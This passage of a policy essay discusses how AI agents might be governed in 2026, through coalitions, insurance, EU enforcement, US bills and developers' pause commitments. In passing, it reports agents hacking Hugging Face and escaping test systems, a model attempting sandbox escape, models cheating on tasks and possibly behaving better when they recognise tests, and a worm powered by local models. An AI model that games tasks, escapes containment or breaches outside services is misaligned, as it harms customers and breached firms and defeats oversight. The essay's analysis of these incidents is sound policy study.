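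Browser makers have a different problem, because Chrome inspects websites on behalf of a person, whereas an agent is itself the visitor. Google also sells agents, so it would have to write rules that bind its own products. It did so with the P-256 deadline, which affected its own certificate authority most, but Do Not Track conflicted with its commercial interest.

When insurers refuse to cover an accident, they raise its expected cost to the customer, but they give no guidance on what to build. The nuclear industry's insurer could reward good practice because it had inspectors' grades for every site, and federal rules required the coverage. AI agents have no common grades, and insurance for them isn't compulsory.

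Large customers may be the most practical source of pressure for safeguards in business agents. A bank can require logs, spending limits and a stop button in its contract and inspect them, and a supplier that refuses loses the sale. People who use consumer agents, such as Maria, don't have this bargaining power.

### What coalitions ask of their members

The passkey coalition needed only three dominant firms. Certificate authorities follow the CA/Browser Forum's rules because browser makers can reject those that don't. AI coalitions also have a few dominant members, but they have almost no way to punish a member that breaks a promise.

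Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. It has published a report on the safeguards that members commonly use, such as removing dangerous material from training data, and the known limitations of those safeguards. The report helps members copy one another but does not oblige them to. The forum has no publicly known power to punish a member that falls behind.

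The Agentic AI Foundation has more leverage because so many developers use MCP. It could require authorisation, which is now optional, in any product labelled as following the standard. But anyone is free to copy MCP, so a developer that disliked the requirement could keep using the protocol without the label. Losing the label would deter developers only if airlines, banks and other services also refused connections from products that lacked it.

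The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 has the broadest membership. Developers that signed it promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training. They will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no deadline or penalty. The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help, but this does not oblige a firm to report an incident.

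Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. She lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government lists nine of each. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked, signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

The White House accord includes Google and Meta, but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan under which the United States will continue to rely on self-regulation. The plan's independent audits could become valuable if customers or insurers asked for the results. Responsible Care's later audits of chemical firms had no measurable effect on accidents, which gives little reason to expect much from audits without consequences.

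### Public measurements

Google and Microsoft changed programming languages largely because of their own bug counts. For agents, the most similar measure is how often they cheat, for example by getting around a task's rules instead of doing the work. Faked work directly harms the customer who paid for it, so the seller has a commercial reason to reduce cheating.

In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares models across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The worst rate was nearly 80 times the best, and Google's models had very different rates, so buyers learn more from a model's score than from its maker's reputation.

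Such a tracker could help with the lemons problem by letting buyers compare products before they pay. Its weaknesses resemble those of other security tests. Gray Swan sells AI security services and chose the scenarios, and a model may behave better if it recognises a test. The scores also measure only how models behave, so a developer could lead the table through better training alone, without building IDs, shared logs or reporting systems.

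Incident counts are even harder to use. Mills reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that evaluators would consider problematic. Some were failed attempts in tests designed to provoke such behavior, and most are not known to have caused harm. Anthropic published one rate that readers can interpret. Its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not complete the task without escaping. A developer that publishes such a number looks worse than one that stays silent, unless all developers run the same test.

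### The EU's powers and the bills before Congress

Government pressure contributed to voluntary adoption when it was backed by a penalty, and providers of general-purpose AI models now face one in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

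At least one developer responded before the Commission could fine it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the EU's code of practice and California's law on advanced AI. It also notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts the companies' internal tests beyond the law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the law would not cover the setting where the most serious known escapes took place.

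Other reporting rules had similar gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials did not think the Hugging Face incident met the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, and that EU rules do not require independent investigations. The public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI firms, and the companies that those firms' agents had breached.

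Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress, none of which is law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

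The US government has also used powers it already had. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. Developers can't easily prepare for such an order because no published standard specifies what would prevent one. After Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House said developers must report incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that the White House put a defence official in charge of designing the process.

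### How agents differ from websites

Chrome can check nearly every website at a single point, and the result is clear because a certificate either carries valid proof of logging or doesn't. An AI agent, by contrast, may act through a browser, a direct connection to another program or a company's internal network. Even where a service can check an agent's identity, a signature doesn't show how the agent will behave next. In the incidents of 2026, the agents began to misbehave while still inside their developers' test systems, where no outside gatekeeper could see them.

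AI developers also risk more by acting first than certificate authorities did. A certificate authority that logged early paid a little more than its competitors, while an AI developer that pauses early may lose its lead. How serious this is depends on what a firm gains by racing alone. Suppose that two developers each value pausing together at 3, racing together at 1 and pausing alone at 0.

- If racing ahead while the other pauses is worth 2, a developer does better by pausing whenever it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to pause too. A public agreement that each can verify may be enough.
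- If racing ahead alone is worth 4, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. An agreement fails unless racing carries a penalty greater than 1.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their situation in the first way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a moderate slowdown in 2026, and Altman supported the call. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's proposal for common thresholds at which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before continuing. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass. Until those are settled, no developer can verify that another has complied, and a developer gives up little by stating support.

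Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can't cancel access, read logs or stop it, and the user can remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Controls at the receiving end still work against such agents, since an airline can limit unsigned requests and a bank can refuse a payment whatever model sent it. Websites and payment services therefore matter more than model developers for controlling agents that run on downloadable models.

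Finally, web security improved through repeated and mostly survivable failures. The worst harm from AI agents might come from a single, very large failure, and a long record of small incidents is weak evidence about that risk. Suppose developers had seen 30,000 incidents without a catastrophe. If the incidents were alike and independent, developers could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk higher than about 1 in 10,000 per incident. At that risk, 300,000 incidents the following year would include about 30 catastrophes on average. The true risk could be far lower, but the record alone couldn't show that. If firms act only after a serious incident, they may act too late.

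### Anthropic's pause commitment as a test

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to stop regardless of what its competitors did. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and that no single company could achieve some of the safeguards that highly capable models would need. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it led the race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant, and it promised to publish regular reports on risk.

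Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told *Time* he was worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up slowly and never set off an alarm. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) describes a harsher statement that the Center for AI Safety organised in November. Its signatories said that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision.

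The model of waiting predicts that such a promise will weaken. One firm bears the burden of keeping it, which grows as competitors catch up, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Outsiders could penalize the firm for withdrawing the promise only by criticizing it, and the criticism did not restore the promise. The promise was also easiest to make in 2023, when the models that would have triggered it were further away.

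Yet OpenAI paused twice in 2026, and Anthropic froze part of its training. These pauses lasted days or weeks and dealt with faults the firms could repair themselves, so each firm could foresee when its pause would end. Anthropic's old promise could have required it to stop for as long as its safeguards fell short, perhaps for years. Incidents have so far led developers to accept short pauses for repairable faults, but nothing in 2026 shows that a developer would accept a long pause alone.

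### The case for voluntary adoption and the case for law

Speed is the best argument for relying on voluntary adoption. OpenAI stopped its riskiest research runs immediately after the Hugging Face attack and rewrote its rules twice by November. A law written in August and based on 30-minute alerts would have looked dated once OpenAI could stop a model in 35 seconds. Developers also know their systems better than a legislature does, and Certificate Transparency spread without a regulator's help. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the White House accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

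Existing law has not worked well enough to justify dismissing this argument. California's threshold missed the best-known incident, and *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) finds deep flaws in both the developers' security and the regulatory structures that oversee them. Rules can also lock in a poor technical choice or cost small firms more than large ones.

The main argument for law is that private parties can't see some safety failures and won't punish others. A website can reject an unsigned request from an agent, but it can't inspect a training run, and customers won't learn of an agent's escape if the developer keeps it secret. For identity and payments, private requirements could plausibly achieve much of what a law would, because the services that deal with agents can check compliance and are harmed by fraud. No private party is similarly placed to enforce containment, independent testing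 or incident reporting.

Some firms that a law would bind support having one. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. It says pacing development will take both collective action by the labs and government intervention. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run of the kind that led to the escapes. It treats full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal that AI developers can't yet meet.

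These firms may benefit from rules that smaller competitors find expensive, so their support is not proof that the rules are good. But their support does fit the example of the two developers. A firm that would pause if others did has reason to want a penalty that applies to all of them, and a law can provide one without waiting for a gatekeeper. Legislators also don't have to choose the technology. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would work like the American limit on cardholders' losses, putting the cost of an agent's mistake on a party that can prevent it.
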